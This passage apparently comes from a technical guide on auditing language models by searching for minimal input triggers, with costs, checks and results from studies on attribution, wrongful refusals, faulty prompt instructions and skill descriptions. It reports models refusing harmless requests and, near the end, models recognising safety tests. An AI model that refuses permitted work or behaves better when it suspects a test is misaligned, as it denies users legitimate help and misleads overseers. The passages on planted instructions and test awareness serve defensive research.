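| NL_DEV (Wikipedia) | 7,957 | 4.6% | 1.1 | 69% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 1,233 | 7.9% | 1.1 | 55% |
| CUAD (legal contracts) | 9,964 | 2.8% | 1.4 | 62% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 891 | 11.3% | 1.2 | 49% |

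Finding the trigger thus costs little more than asking the question once, whereas deleting one sentence at a time from the full Qasper documents cost over 100 times as much. The search costs so little mainly because the ranking was usually good. On the first three collections, three blocks or fewer were enough in at least three quarters of cases, so most tests sent only a small part of the document. When the researchers resampled the data so that 80 percent of cases needed more than eight blocks, the top-down search cost less than half as much as the bottom-up one.

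These ratios measure money, not calls, and they apply to a search with one call per test at temperature 0. The researchers also computed the rankings beforehand. An auditor who needs nine calls per test will probably pay several times more, even with cached text.

BLIP's results always reproduced the original answer, but this follows from the method, which only returns sets that have passed a test. Two further collections, each with 100 questions about tables of 64,000 tokens, provide a stronger check because the correct evidence is known. BLIP's result always included every table row that the answer depended on, and in 96 to 100 percent of cases it included no others. Language models asked to name the rows identified exactly the right ones in 58 to 83 percent of cases. Retrieval by similarity did so in 32 to 68 percent, even when the researchers specified how many rows to return.

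BLIP can also look for several triggers by splitting the text into halves and searching the more promising halves first. Searching for up to five triggers instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of asking the original question. Unlike the final tests in group testing, this search doesn't prove that the list of triggers is complete.

Ranking helps less if the auditor already uses binary search. In the 200-sentence file, suppose the three trigger sentences lie in the top four of 20 blocks. Four bottom-up tests leave 40 sentences, and binary search among those takes at most 21 more tests. The total of 25 is only two fewer than the original 27, although the auditor sends less than half as much text. The large saving in BLIP's experiments is measured against deleting sentences one at a time.

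### Attribution scores as guesses

Ranking the parts of the input by similarity to the question works poorly when the cause looks unrelated, as when a stray remark triggers a refusal. *Attribution* methods instead rank the parts by how much they affect the output.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete each sentence with probability one half and measure how probable the model's original answer remains. They repeat this many times and fit a formula that predicts the result by adding one weight for each sentence present. Their fitting procedure, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits inputs where only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

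Adding up weights can't represent an interaction, but the weights can still show which units take part in one. With a yes-or-no score and enough random sets, passages 3 and 11 of the running example each get a weight of 0.5 and the other passages get zero. If passage 14 also triggers the false answer alone, it gets 0.75 and passages 3 and 11 get 0.25 each. A leave-one-out test would flag none of the three in that case. Large triggers are hard to detect, as they are with Fourier coefficients, because the weight of each unit shrinks as the trigger grows. If the only trigger has ten units, each gets a weight of only 0.002.

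Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to look for planted instructions, which ranked first more than 95 percent of the time. Some test sets were very small, with 20 handwritten attacks in one and 22 automatically generated ones in another. In one failure, the planted text changed only a detail of the answer but still ranked among the top three. In another, a model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, and the top-ranked sentence was about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so the sentence about the protester was a likely cause. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores in a defence that activates when a piece of untrusted text appears to override the user's request.

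The bandit method of Pan and colleagues uses earlier results to choose each set of sentences. It keeps an estimate of each sentence's weight and of how uncertain that estimate is. For each call, it draws a plausible weight for every sentence, sends the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, and uses the result to update its estimates. It therefore often sends sentences with high estimated weights, but still sometimes tries those whose weights are uncertain. On 200 HotpotQA questions with a budget of 40 calls, it ranked a human-marked evidence sentence first 78 percent of the time. SHAP, a standard method that chooses its sets without using earlier results, did so 68 percent of the time.

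The bandit method's advantage is largest when calls are scarce. After 20 calls, removing the three sentences it ranked highest lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.62, compared with 0.36 for SHAP's top three. After 100 calls, the drops were 0.69 and 0.70.

Both methods need the probability of each token in the original answer, which some services do not provide. Without these probabilities, the auditor can get the ranking from a smaller model instead of relying on a judge's verdicts. Liu and colleagues compute leave-one-out scores on a small model from the same family as the large one. On HotpotQA, the half of the sources that the small model ranked highest contained 90 percent of those that mattered for a 70-billion-parameter model's answers. The auditor can run the small model privately, but a closed model may have no open model in its family.

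*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It trains a separate model on the audited model's prompts and responses, after which ranking takes no further calls. This suits an auditor who examines many outputs of one model, but the separate model could become outdated if the service changes.

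| Source of the ranking | Calls to the audited model | Needs its token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, or scores from another model | none | no |
| Leave-one-out on a smaller relative | none | no |
| Rezaee and colleagues | many for training, then none | no |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | 32 or more | yes |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 to 60 | yes |

ProxySPEX can also supply a ranking but needs far more calls. A model's own written reasoning sometimes contains useful hints. In the 200-sentence example, a ranking that uses 32 calls is worthwhile only if it saves at least four tests of nine calls each.

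### When the model already knows the answer

A low attribution score does not prove that a sentence is irrelevant. The model may have learned the same fact in training, so removing the sentence may change nothing. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) further trained three open models on cybersecurity texts and compared how four attribution methods ranked the same passages before and after this training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. They also adapted the methods to detect whether a passage contributed new information or repeated something the model already knew. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

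The scores were more useful for finding passages that are sufficient. With the larger of two Qwen models and six passages per question, the passage that TracLLM ranked highest recovered 86 percent of the accuracy gained from the full context, and its top three recovered all of it. ContextCite's top three recovered 78 percent.

An exact search handles prior knowledge correctly because it tests only what this model needs in the input to show the behaviour. If the model had learned in training who signed the incident form, passage 11 alone would trigger the false answer, and {11} would be the correct result. If it had learned the whole answer, it would still give that answer in the control with every unit removed. The auditor should therefore use attribution scores only to decide which sentences to test first.

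### Choosing a method

If calls are slow but can run in parallel, an auditor who expects a single trigger of k units can prepare random sets that each keep a unit with probability k/(k + 1). Under monotonicity, every set that gives a "yes" contains the whole trigger, so any unit missing from it is irrelevant. For a trigger of three sentences in a file of 200, each set keeps about three quarters of the file, and 90 sets leave less than a 1 percent chance that any irrelevant sentence remains, whereas leave-one-out testing would need 200 sets. At nine calls per set, the 90 sets take 810 calls, more than three times the 243 needed for the binary search, but they can all run in one round.

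*What made you do this?* (2018) finds several separate triggers by backward selection, which repeatedly removes the least important unit. The number of evaluations is proportional to n² times the number of triggers, where n is the number of units. Finding three triggers in 200 sentences therefore takes on the order of 120,000 evaluations. Running each step's evaluations in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce their number, so the method can still exceed a limit on calls.

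The table assumes a file of 200 sentences and, except where it says otherwise, a monotone behaviour.

| What the auditor expects | Method | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger of a few sentences, location unknown | Binary search | at most 27 for three sentences |
| One trigger of a few sentences, with a good ranking | Top-ranked blocks first, then binary search | about 25 for three sentences, with much less text |
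| One trigger of more than about 22 sentences | One-by-one removal | 200 |
| Several triggers of one sentence each | Binary splitting | at most 18 for two triggers |
| Several triggers of two or three sentences | Repeated binary search, then the last tests | at most 68 for three separate pairs |
| A behaviour that may not be monotone | ddmin, or BLIP's repeated passes | hard to predict |
| One short trigger, with slow calls that can run in parallel | Random sets chosen in advance | 90 for three sentences |

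Noise affects how many calls each test needs more than it affects which search to use. If about 2 percent of calls are wrong, the binary search uses the fewest calls when it screens with single calls and confirms with Wald's test. At about 10 percent, using Wald's test at every step is better. If many sets are close to the threshold, any search will need many calls.

### Stopping early

If the calls run out, the auditor should report the smallest set that has passed a full test and call it a trigger, without claiming that it is minimal. Passing a single screening call is not enough, so a plan that uses screening should reserve nine calls for a final confirmation.

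The methods differ in how far they have reduced the input when the calls run out. Suppose the budget for the 200-sentence file is 99 calls, or 11 tests of nine calls each. One-by-one removal from the end will have reduced the file to 189 sentences. If the trigger is sentences 50, 100 and 150, binary search will have found sentence 150 and reduced the file to 112 sentences. The auditor can report that these 112 sentences trigger the behaviour and that sentence 150 is necessary among them, because the test of sentences 1 to 149 gave a "no". A search that starts with a good ranking may be down to 40 sentences after four tests. Ranking first is therefore worthwhile on a tight budget, even though it hardly changes the number of tests in a complete search.

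It can also make sense to stop before using all the calls. Reducing ten sentences to three by removing one at a time takes up to ten more tests, or 90 calls, and a person can read ten sentences in a minute. Ten sentences may be short enough to help a journalist check a name, but an auditor who wants to tell a developer that every sentence in the trigger is necessary has to run those tests.

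## Checking a trigger before reporting it

A search ends with a set of units that passed a test, often on only a few calls and under assumptions such as monotonicity. Five checks can show whether the result is reliable. For the running example, the first four take 140 calls, 20 for each set whose rate must be measured. The input for these calls costs about $5.20 at Fable 5's list price, mostly because 60 of them send all or nearly all of the file.

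### Repeating the result on fresh calls

A search tests many sets and keeps those that pass, so it tends to keep some that passed by chance. Suppose a set produces the behaviour in only 30 percent of calls. A majority vote over nine calls accepts it with probability 0.1, but a search that tests 20 such sets will accept at least one with probability 0.88. An accepted set must have shown the behaviour in at least five of its nine calls, so those calls overstate its true rate.

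The auditor starts by sending the trigger 20 more times. If it produces the behaviour every time, its success rate is above 86 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a trigger with a rate of 86 percent would succeed 20 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time. With 19 successes, the bound falls to 78 percent. The auditor should report that figure, because running another 20 calls in the hope of a perfect score would select for luck. If none of the 20 calls produces the behaviour, the rate is below 14 percent at the same confidence. The auditor also repeats the control on the full input the same day.

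Alfageeh and colleagues shortened the worked examples in a prompt for six open models and accepted a shorter version only if it reproduced the original output twice. They then ran each final prompt ten more times. At temperature 0, four of the six models reproduced the original output every time, and at temperature 0.5, only three did.

### Removing each unit again

Next, the auditor tries removing each unit of the trigger again to find any unnecessary units left in because of a false "no" or a wrong assumption of monotonicity.

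In the running example, this means sending passage 3 alone and passage 11 alone, 20 times each. The rates can show that a unit makes the behaviour more frequent without being necessary for it. Suppose the false answer appears in 95 percent of calls with both passages and in 60 percent with passage 11 alone. If the threshold is 50 percent, passage 11 is a trigger by itself, and passage 3 only makes the false answer more frequent. The report should give both rates.

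### Comparing with random sets of the same size

Some behaviours appear on almost any short input. In the earlier file of 50 passages, any six passages triggered the behaviour. A search of that file will usually return six particular passages, and removing any one of them stops the behaviour, so those six seem to be a specific trigger. Testing other sets of six would show that the choice of passages makes no difference.

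Questions with few possible answers need this comparison most. If the original answer was "yes", irrelevant passages may produce a "yes" half the time.

For the running example, the auditor draws 20 random pairs from the other 14 passages and calls the model once on each. The pairs should have about as many tokens as the trigger. If none gives the false answer, the average rate of that answer across such pairs is below 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. The auditor should examine any pair that does give the false answer, because it may contain another trigger.

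### Changing the trigger inside the full input

The auditor then removes passages 3 and 11 from the full file and tests the remaining 14. If the model still gives the false answer, the file contains another trigger, as it did when passage 14 named the officer outright. If the false answer disappears, the developer knows that removing these two passages stops it in this file.

Rewording the passages avoids the gaps that deletion leaves, and it can show what the model is responding to. For example, the auditor can change a fact. Suppose passage 3 says that Officer Reed signed the incident form, and the auditor changes the name to Hale. If the model now accuses Hale, it is using the content of the passage. If it still accuses Reed, it is getting the name from somewhere else.

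The other version keeps the facts and changes the wording. If the model still gives the false answer, that answer depends on the passages' meaning. If the model no longer gives it, particular words matter, and the auditor can search the two passages word by word.

### Trying other inputs and other models

A trigger from one file may not work anywhere else. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) shortened prompts by rewriting them, and they caution that a minimal prompt that reproduces one output may fail after small changes to the task. The auditor can add passages 3 and 11 to ten other case files and count how often the false answer appears with and without them. If the trigger works in most of the files, the developer has a general fault to fix. If it works in none, something in those files may be cancelling it, and the auditor should claim only that it works in the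 original file.

Testing the trigger on other models helps to show how widespread the problem is. A trigger that fails on another model is still a valid finding about the audited model. Alfageeh and colleagues found that the shortest prompts generally transferred worst to other models, which suggests that a very small trigger may depend on one model's peculiarities.

### The problem with fragments

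The main objection to this approach is that a reduced input may be unlike anything the model receives in use. The model's response could then result from a quirk in how it handles fragments and have little to do with why it misbehaved on the full input. The best-known evidence for this comes from studies, published between 2018 and 2020, of small neural networks that each performed one task.

*What made you do this?* introduced *sufficient input subsets*, which are triggers for a network's decision. The method needs a graded score, such as the probability that the network assigns to its decision, and a threshold for that score. It works as follows:

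1. Try masking each remaining unit in turn, and permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat until every unit is masked.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore units in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored units are the sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original input and search the rest in the same way. Stop when the remaining units score below the threshold.

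The first step continues past the threshold because the score can fall below it and rise again later. For 16 units, this step takes 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 evaluations. The resulting subset is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single unit from it takes the score below the threshold. This holds because the method always masks the unit whose removal leaves the highest score, and for this subset even that score is below the threshold.

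The researchers applied this to networks that predicted how beer reviewers had rated a beer's aroma. People had marked the sentences about aroma in some reviews, but those sentences were often not enough to preserve the network's decision. Subsets of a review that were sufficient for one network usually didn't work for another. One network gave high aroma ratings in response to "delicious" or "very nice" alone. These fragments reveal a real fault, even though they look odd, because the network was treating general praise as praise of the aroma.

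In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), the same four researchers, Carter, Jain and colleagues, found stranger triggers in images. They took networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and masked 95 percent of the pixels in each photograph, choosing the 5 percent to keep by backward selection, the procedure in the first step above. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

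| Network | Full images | 5% of pixels, chosen by backward selection | 5% of pixels, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people classified the selected pixels correctly 19.2 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for people who see whole images. On larger photographs from ImageNet, another network needed an average of 9 percent of the image to be 90 percent confident. For a photograph of a pizza, the pixels it needed mostly showed the outline of the plate and the table behind it.

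These subsets would pass the comparison with random sets, because random pixels gave accuracy no better than chance. They would fail a test on other models. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet18 reached only 25.8 percent on them, and the other two designs reached 29.2 and 27.5 percent.

Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels are nevertheless real patterns in the data. New networks trained only on these pixels classified the selected pixels of new images with 92 to 95 percent accuracy, compared with 50 to 54 percent for networks trained and tested on random pixels. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the original network was used to select pixels that supported its prediction for the whole image, so the selection itself may reveal that prediction.

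Text can be cut just as far without changing a model's answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question as long as the network's answer stayed the same. One network read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and was asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It still answered correctly when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered the shortened questions, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100. They also saw little difference between these questions and ones with words deleted at random.

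These reduced inputs sometimes transferred to other networks. In a task with three possible answers, a second network gave the same answer as the first on 81.3 percent of 150 reduced inputs. A trigger that works on another model therefore doesn't necessarily make sense, because both models may have learned the same shortcut from the same data.

Much of the oddity came from how the networks had been trained. Feng and colleagues trained their network further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?".

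### Do language models respond to fragments in the same way?

Current language models are much larger and are trained on far more varied text. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on shortened questions. A fixed rule first removed words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, then everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, and at the strictest levels the verbs too. Accuracy fell as the rule removed more words, to below 10% in the worst cases.

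So these models' answers do depend on what is left of the question. But a fixed rule removes the same kinds of words whether or not the model needs them, so it is more like the random pixels than the selected ones. A search could still find strange fragments that produce the same answer.

Zhou and colleagues did search for fragments, and reduced two harmless questions to "create misleading" and "convincing hoaxes", both of which the model refused. Nobody would send either fragment as a message, but unlike with "did", it is easy to guess why the model refused. Neither of these two studies both compared fragments from a search with random ones and asked people to interpret them, so it remains unclear how often searches on language models produce meaningless fragments.

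### Keeping the trigger close to natural text

The auditor can avoid most fragments by working with whole sentences or passages. In a user study by Lin and colleagues, eight people judged sentence-level triggers for answers about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated the triggers 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for text retrieved by similarity to the question. In 82 percent of cases, they found nothing missing or superfluous in the triggers. The study was small and dealt with ordinary questions rather than misbehaviour, but its participants showed little of the confusion that the shortened Tesla question caused.

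If the trigger has to consist of words, the auditor can test a short, natural sentence containing them, such as "How do I create a misleading email?" for "create misleading". If the model refuses this as well, broken grammar is not the reason. A program can also reject ungrammatical candidates during the search without querying the audited model.

The intermediate steps of the search are also worth reading. Feng and colleagues give an example with the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", asked about a paragraph that says where each of two teams practised. The search removed "Broncos" first, and the network still gave the right answer with almost the same confidence. This one removal already shows that the network was ignoring which team the question was about. An auditor who has saved every accepted set can report the shortest one that still makes sense to a reader,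 along with the final trigger.

The best way to check whether a trigger matters in ordinary use is to remove or reword it in the full input, so that the model still sees a nearly complete, natural text. If the behaviour stops, the trigger matters in ordinary use. If the behaviour continues, the fragment may cause it only when shown alone, or the input may contain a second trigger that hides the effect of changing the first. The auditor can search the remaining text for that second trigger. If the search finds ordinary sentences that cause the behaviour, the developer will probably learn more from them than from the fragment.

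A trigger that looks like nonsense should still go into the report if it passes these checks. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to give sensible-looking explanations can mislead people about a model that relies on nonsense.

### False conclusions from a correct search

Even if every test result is correct, the trigger may produce the behaviour for a different reason than the full input did. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a scientific paper appeared. One minimal trigger was an entry in its reference list for a different paper from the same year. The model gave the right year from that entry alone, but the entry does not support the answer. The auditor can detect this by changing the year in the entry, which will change the answer from the entry alone but probably not the answer from the full paper.

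The model may also have refused the fragment "create misleading" and the full question for different reasons. The full question asked how to create a misleading email "for a security awareness training exercise". The search removed this harmless purpose, and the model may have refused the fragment because it reads like a request to deceive someone. Replacing "misleading" with "practice" in the full question would test whether "misleading" triggered the original refusal.

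Minimal triggers are also a poor guide when a model computes an average. Lin and colleagues point out that if a model averages the numbers 1 to 5, the set {3} reproduces the answer. The sets {1, 5} and {2, 4} are minimal triggers too. Yet 3 is the only number that can be removed from the full list without changing the average. For an average, leave-one-out tests are more informative than a trigger.

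Counts with an upper limit cause similar trouble. If the model is asked to list the officers a file mentions at most three times, one mention of each may be enough to reproduce the list. The trigger then leaves out the other mentions, which a reader would need to check the count. A sum of positive numbers doesn't have this problem, because leaving out any number changes the total.

The most common mistake is probably treating one trigger as the only cause. The auditor should write "these passages are enough to cause the false answer" unless they have also shown that no other trigger exists.

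### What the report should state

Another auditor should be able to repeat the tests and see how far the claim goes. For the running example, with passage 14 as a second trigger, the report might contain the following:

- **Units:** 16 passages of about 500 tokens each. The question was always present.
- **Removal method:** deletion, with the remaining passages in their original order.
- **Judge:** a program that checks whether the answer names Officer Reed as the person who used force, and a person who read 50 of the outputs and agreed with the program on all of them.
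- **Threshold:** a set counts as a trigger if at least half of the calls on it give the false answer.
- **Calls:** the model's name, the dates and the settings, with 81 calls for the search and 140 for the checks. The trigger gave the false answer in 20 of 20 fresh calls.
- **Type of minimality:** subset-minimal, because passage 3 alone, passage 11 alone and the empty input did not give the false answer. It is not the smallest trigger, because passage 14 is enough by itself.
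- **Assumptions:** the search assumed monotonicity, but the finding that passages 3 and 11 form a minimal trigger does not depend on it, because the auditor tested every smaller set directly.
- **Failed checks:** with passages 3 and 11 removed, the full file still gave the false answer in 19 of 20 calls. Removing these two passages will therefore not fix the problem.

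## What searches on language models have found

Researchers have searched for triggers in inputs ranging from eight words to 502 paragraphs. Lin and colleagues used BLIP to trace answers about documents, and other studies cover wrongful refusals, faulty instructions, redundant examples and harmful decisions by AI agents. Some studies checked their results more thoroughly than others, so some of the triggers are much better established.

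### Wrongful refusals

Zhou and colleagues studied six models, from Google's small gemma-3-1b-it to OpenAI's gpt-5. They traced refusals on two sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. XSTest contains handwritten questions of about 8 words, and OR-Bench contains machine-written questions of about 18 words.

Their search is a version of ddmin that only removes blocks, first of sentences and then of words, and does not test small blocks alone. Take the question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" If the model refused every fragment containing "kill", the search would make six calls:

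1. Without "How do I kill a": no refusal.
2. Without "python process running in the background": refusal, so the first five words are left.
3. Without "How do": refusal, so "I kill a" is left.
4. Without "I": refusal, so "kill a" is left.
5. Without "kill": no refusal.
6. Without "a": refusal, so only "kill" is left.

One-by-one removal would take 11 calls on this question. The savings in the experiments were much smaller. The table gives averages over the six models.

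| Collection | Words per prompt | Calls per search | Tokens sent, relative to the prompt | Refusals fixed by rewording the trigger | Refusals fixed by rewording the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 8.5 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| OR-Bench | 18.4 | 17.7 | 9.3 | 52.0% | 63.9% |

One-by-one removal takes one test per word, so it would have needed about two fewer calls than this search on XSTest and about one more on OR-Bench. When a single word among eight always causes a refusal, finding it takes at most six calls, so many prompts probably had longer triggers, or refusals that disappeared and returned as the text changed. Binary search would not have helped much either, since it can take 18 tests to find three words among 18. The main advantage of this search over a single pass of one-by-one removal is that its result is 1-minimal even when refusals are not monotone.

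That guarantee requires correct tests. Zhou and colleagues made one call per test at temperature 0 and used Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety model, to decide whether each response was a refusal. Three experts labelled 400 of the responses, 200 with each verdict, and agreed with all of the "no refusal" verdicts and 194 of the "refusal" verdicts. The six errors were false positives, which harm a search more than false negatives do. If 3 percent of the "refusal" verdicts are wrong, independently of each other, a search that accepts five reductions has a 14 percent chance of accepting at least one by mistake. A few fresh calls on the final trigger would catch most of these mistakes.

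The last two columns of the table come from a test in which gpt-4o reworded the trigger and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The researchers compared this with rewording the whole prompt. On OR-Bench, 48 percent of the refusals remained after the trigger was reworded. Either the new wording also caused a refusal, or the prompt contained a second trigger. Rewording the whole prompt worked better there, and Zhou and colleagues give leftover triggers as one reason. The higher success rate on XSTest seems to be based on few prompts. For example, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 is 92.31 percent, which would equal 12 successes out of 13.

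The researchers also built new harmless prompts around the triggers they had found. Alibaba's qwen3-30b refused 29.6 percent of the prompts with one trigger, 37.9 percent of those with two and 31.1 percent of those with three. It had refused 29.4 percent of the original OR-Bench prompts, so including one known trigger made almost no difference. A phrase that causes a refusal alone therefore often fails to cause one inside a harmless request, which suggests that refusals are much less monotone than the document answers Lin and colleagues tested. The comparison is loose, however, because the surrounding text was new and the researchers had discarded prompts that two other models rated as too harmful or too obviously harmless.

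For gpt-5, the search produced 994 triggers from OR-Bench, which the researchers sorted into 15 groups such as malware, drugs and forged documents. They conclude that all the triggers relate to safety. But OR-Bench prompts are already about such topics, so random words from them might often look related to safety too. Some of the published triggers are odd fragments, such as "some questionable methods taxes?". The search split the text at spaces, so it could only keep or remove "taxes?" as a unit, and the trigger may depend on the question mark rather than the word.

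Zhou and colleagues tested the coding assistant Aider with gpt-5-mini as its model. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless programming requests, and rewording the trigger fixed 121 of these refusals. A list of trigger phrases helps developers correct a filter, but people can misuse known triggers, so auditors should consider who receives the list.

### Faulty instructions in a long prompt

Zhu and colleagues worked with much longer inputs and used the model's citations to narrow the search. In its written reasoning, the model had to cite the tags of the sentences or paragraphs it used, and the search then covered only those.

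They applied this to an internal system that compares signed contracts with the data an analyst has entered from them. In early tests, the system kept reporting a difference between account numbers that were the same. The input had 502 tagged paragraphs, and the model cited 21 pieces in its reasoning. After 28 runs, the search had reduced these to three: an instruction, the piece of the contract with the account number, and the matching piece of the data. The instruction said that a "12-digit account ID should strictly match" but did not allow for hyphens. The developers changed the rule and added examples with hyphens, and the error disappeared.

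The successful correction is good evidence that the instruction mattered, because it changed only one part of a nearly complete input. The evidence that the three pieces are a trigger is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues restricted only the citations at the start of the model's answer, and the model could still read the whole input. Confirming a trigger would require sending the three pieces alone and checking whether the model behaves the same way.

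The search also never tested the paragraphs that the model had not cited. Running the model once on only the 21 cited pieces would have shown whether the error depended on anything else. At most a few of the 28 runs can have been repeats, since removing the 21 pieces one by one would take 21 runs. Having so few repeats may not have mattered here, because the full input produced the error consistently.

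The researchers' experiments with an invented family give some reason to trust the citations. When 11 models saw only the sentences they had cited, they answered every question correctly. Without those sentences, ten of the models were right at most 5 percent of the time. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, still answered 23.3 percent correctly by using other sentences to trace a longer route through the family tree.

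Those answers were correct. In another test, the researchers planted false facts in a description made up of 42 pieces. When the model gave a wrong answer, it cited 13 of the pieces, and the search reduced these to seven. The seven included the planted facts, although the questions did not ask about them directly. A minimal trigger for this kind of error can contain both true and false statements, because the answer depended on several family relationships. A reader still has to work out which statement is wrong.

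For errors that come and go, Zhu and colleagues use a *suspiciousness score* instead of a search. They use their majority vote to sort repeated runs into passing and failing ones, then compare what the model cited in each group:

score(s) = share of failing runs that cite s − share of passing runs that cite s.

For example, if all three failing runs cite a sentence and only one of the seven passing runs does, the sentence's score is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. A high score suggests that the sentence misleads the model, and a strongly negative score that the model goes wrong when it overlooks the sentence. The calculation needs no further calls to the model, but it measures only correlation, so it does not show that removing the sentence would change the answer.

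The vote can also be wrong. In the paper's own illustration, the question is whether a cloud function has to belong to the same account as the software image it runs. Seven of the ten runs produce "yes" and three produce "no", so the method counts "no" as the failure, even though the paper elsewhere gives "no" as the correct answer. The highest-scoring sentences are therefore those that led to the correct answers.

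In the contract system, the score led to a useful correction. The system sometimes extracted the wrong spending commitments. One high-scoring piece was an instruction to look for commitments in the main contract or its amendments, without specifying which took precedence. The other was a passage in the main contract. Amazon's coding assistant received the five highest-scoring pieces and proposed a sentence giving precedence to the amendments. With that sentence added, all ten new runs were correct and cited the same pieces. Before the change, the most common pattern of citations had appeared in six of ten runs. Ten correct runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, so this correction needs more testing than the one for account numbers.

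### Redundant examples and descriptions

The same kind of search can find which parts of a prompt are needed for a correct output. Alfageeh and colleagues used ddmin to shorten a 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to translate programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a shorter version only if the model produced the expected formulas for two test inputs.

Across six models and two temperatures, the search removed an average of 65.3 percent of the characters, ranging from 38.4 to 87.3 percent. It removed 72.6 percent of the characters in explanations of how one request relates to the next, but only 42.6 percent of those in the labels that number the requests. The models' behaviour apparently depended more on the format of the answer than on the explanations.

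All 12 runs shortened the same example, so the average of 65 percent is weak evidence about prompts in general. The evidence on model size is also weak. Larger models tended to need less of the example, but Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model needed more than either of the two smallest. A second analysis attributes 91 percent of the variation to "model family", but it treats each of the six models as a separate family, so this figure mainly shows that two runs of the same model gave similar results.

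Alfageeh and colleagues do not report a control with the entire worked example removed, so it is unclear how much of the task the models could have done from the rest of the prompt. This matters most for Llama-3.3-70B, which needed only about 29 tokens of the example.

They also ran each shortened example ten times on each of the other five models and measured how much of the expected output those models reproduced. The table shows four of the results at temperature 0.

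| Model used in the search | Characters removed | Tokens left | Average accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4% | 153 | 88.8% |
| gemma-2-9b | 63.5% | 90 | 96.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 70.4% | 63 | no usable output |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3% | 29 | below 50% |

Of the 30 pairs of a shortened example and another model, 22 gave usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1 percent. Counting the other eight as zero lowers the average to 57 percent. The two longest examples transferred best, but length does not fully explain the differences, because the 29-token example worked on some models and the 63-token example worked on none.

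At temperature 0.5, the search on Qwen-2.5-32b stopped at about 97 tokens, and the other models reached 93.4 percent accuracy with that version. Two searches on the same model and text gave very different results on other models. An auditor who wants to show that several models share a fault could require each reduction to pass on two of them, which would double the number of calls.

*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies ddmin to another part of an agent's input, the short descriptions that a coding agent uses to decide which *skills* to load. Skills are packages of instructions for particular tasks. The researchers divided each description into clauses and removed those that a model did not need in order to choose the right skill. To save time, they ran the search in a simulation, where the model had to choose between the right skill, four similar ones and an invented decoy.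 A shorter description passed if the model chose correctly for every test request. In one case, the search removed a long list of phrases for recognising a marketing request, and the description shrank from 87 tokens to 32.

The researchers then tried the shortened descriptions of 600 skills in Claude Code, the agent that would actually use them.

| Result in the real agent | Skills |
|---|---|
| The shortened description worked | 252 |
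| It worked after the researchers restored some clauses | 245 |
| They had to return to the original description | 39 |
| The original description did not work either | 64 |

The shortened version failed at first for 284 (53 percent) of the 536 skills whose original description worked. Gao and colleagues also reworded the remaining clauses after the search, so some failures may come from the rewording. Even so, auditors who search on a cheaper model or a simplified version of a service to save calls have to test the final trigger on the real system, and should expect many triggers to fail. Gao and colleagues report preserving the choice of skill in 100 percent of the 536 cases, but this figure includes the 39 original descriptions.

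After both steps, the descriptions were 48 percent shorter on average. Many skills had no usable description at first, so this average includes descriptions that a model wrote for the experiment. The 171 descriptions that already had more than 40 tokens shrank by 56.5 percent. The researchers also shortened each skill's main instructions, but by sorting the content into types instead of using ddmin.

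### Cues that an input is a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Several studies from 2026 investigate which features of an input lead a model to recognise a test. They compare versions of a prompt or examine the model's internal activations, but do not search for minimal triggers.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether conversations came from a test or real use. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

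They then used 5,733 prompts that separately vary format (benchmark question or casual message) and context (test or real use). The best score fell to 0.622. gemma2-9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled almost everything that looked like a benchmark as a test. It was right on more than 90 percent of the benchmark-style prompts from tests and on almost none of those from real use.

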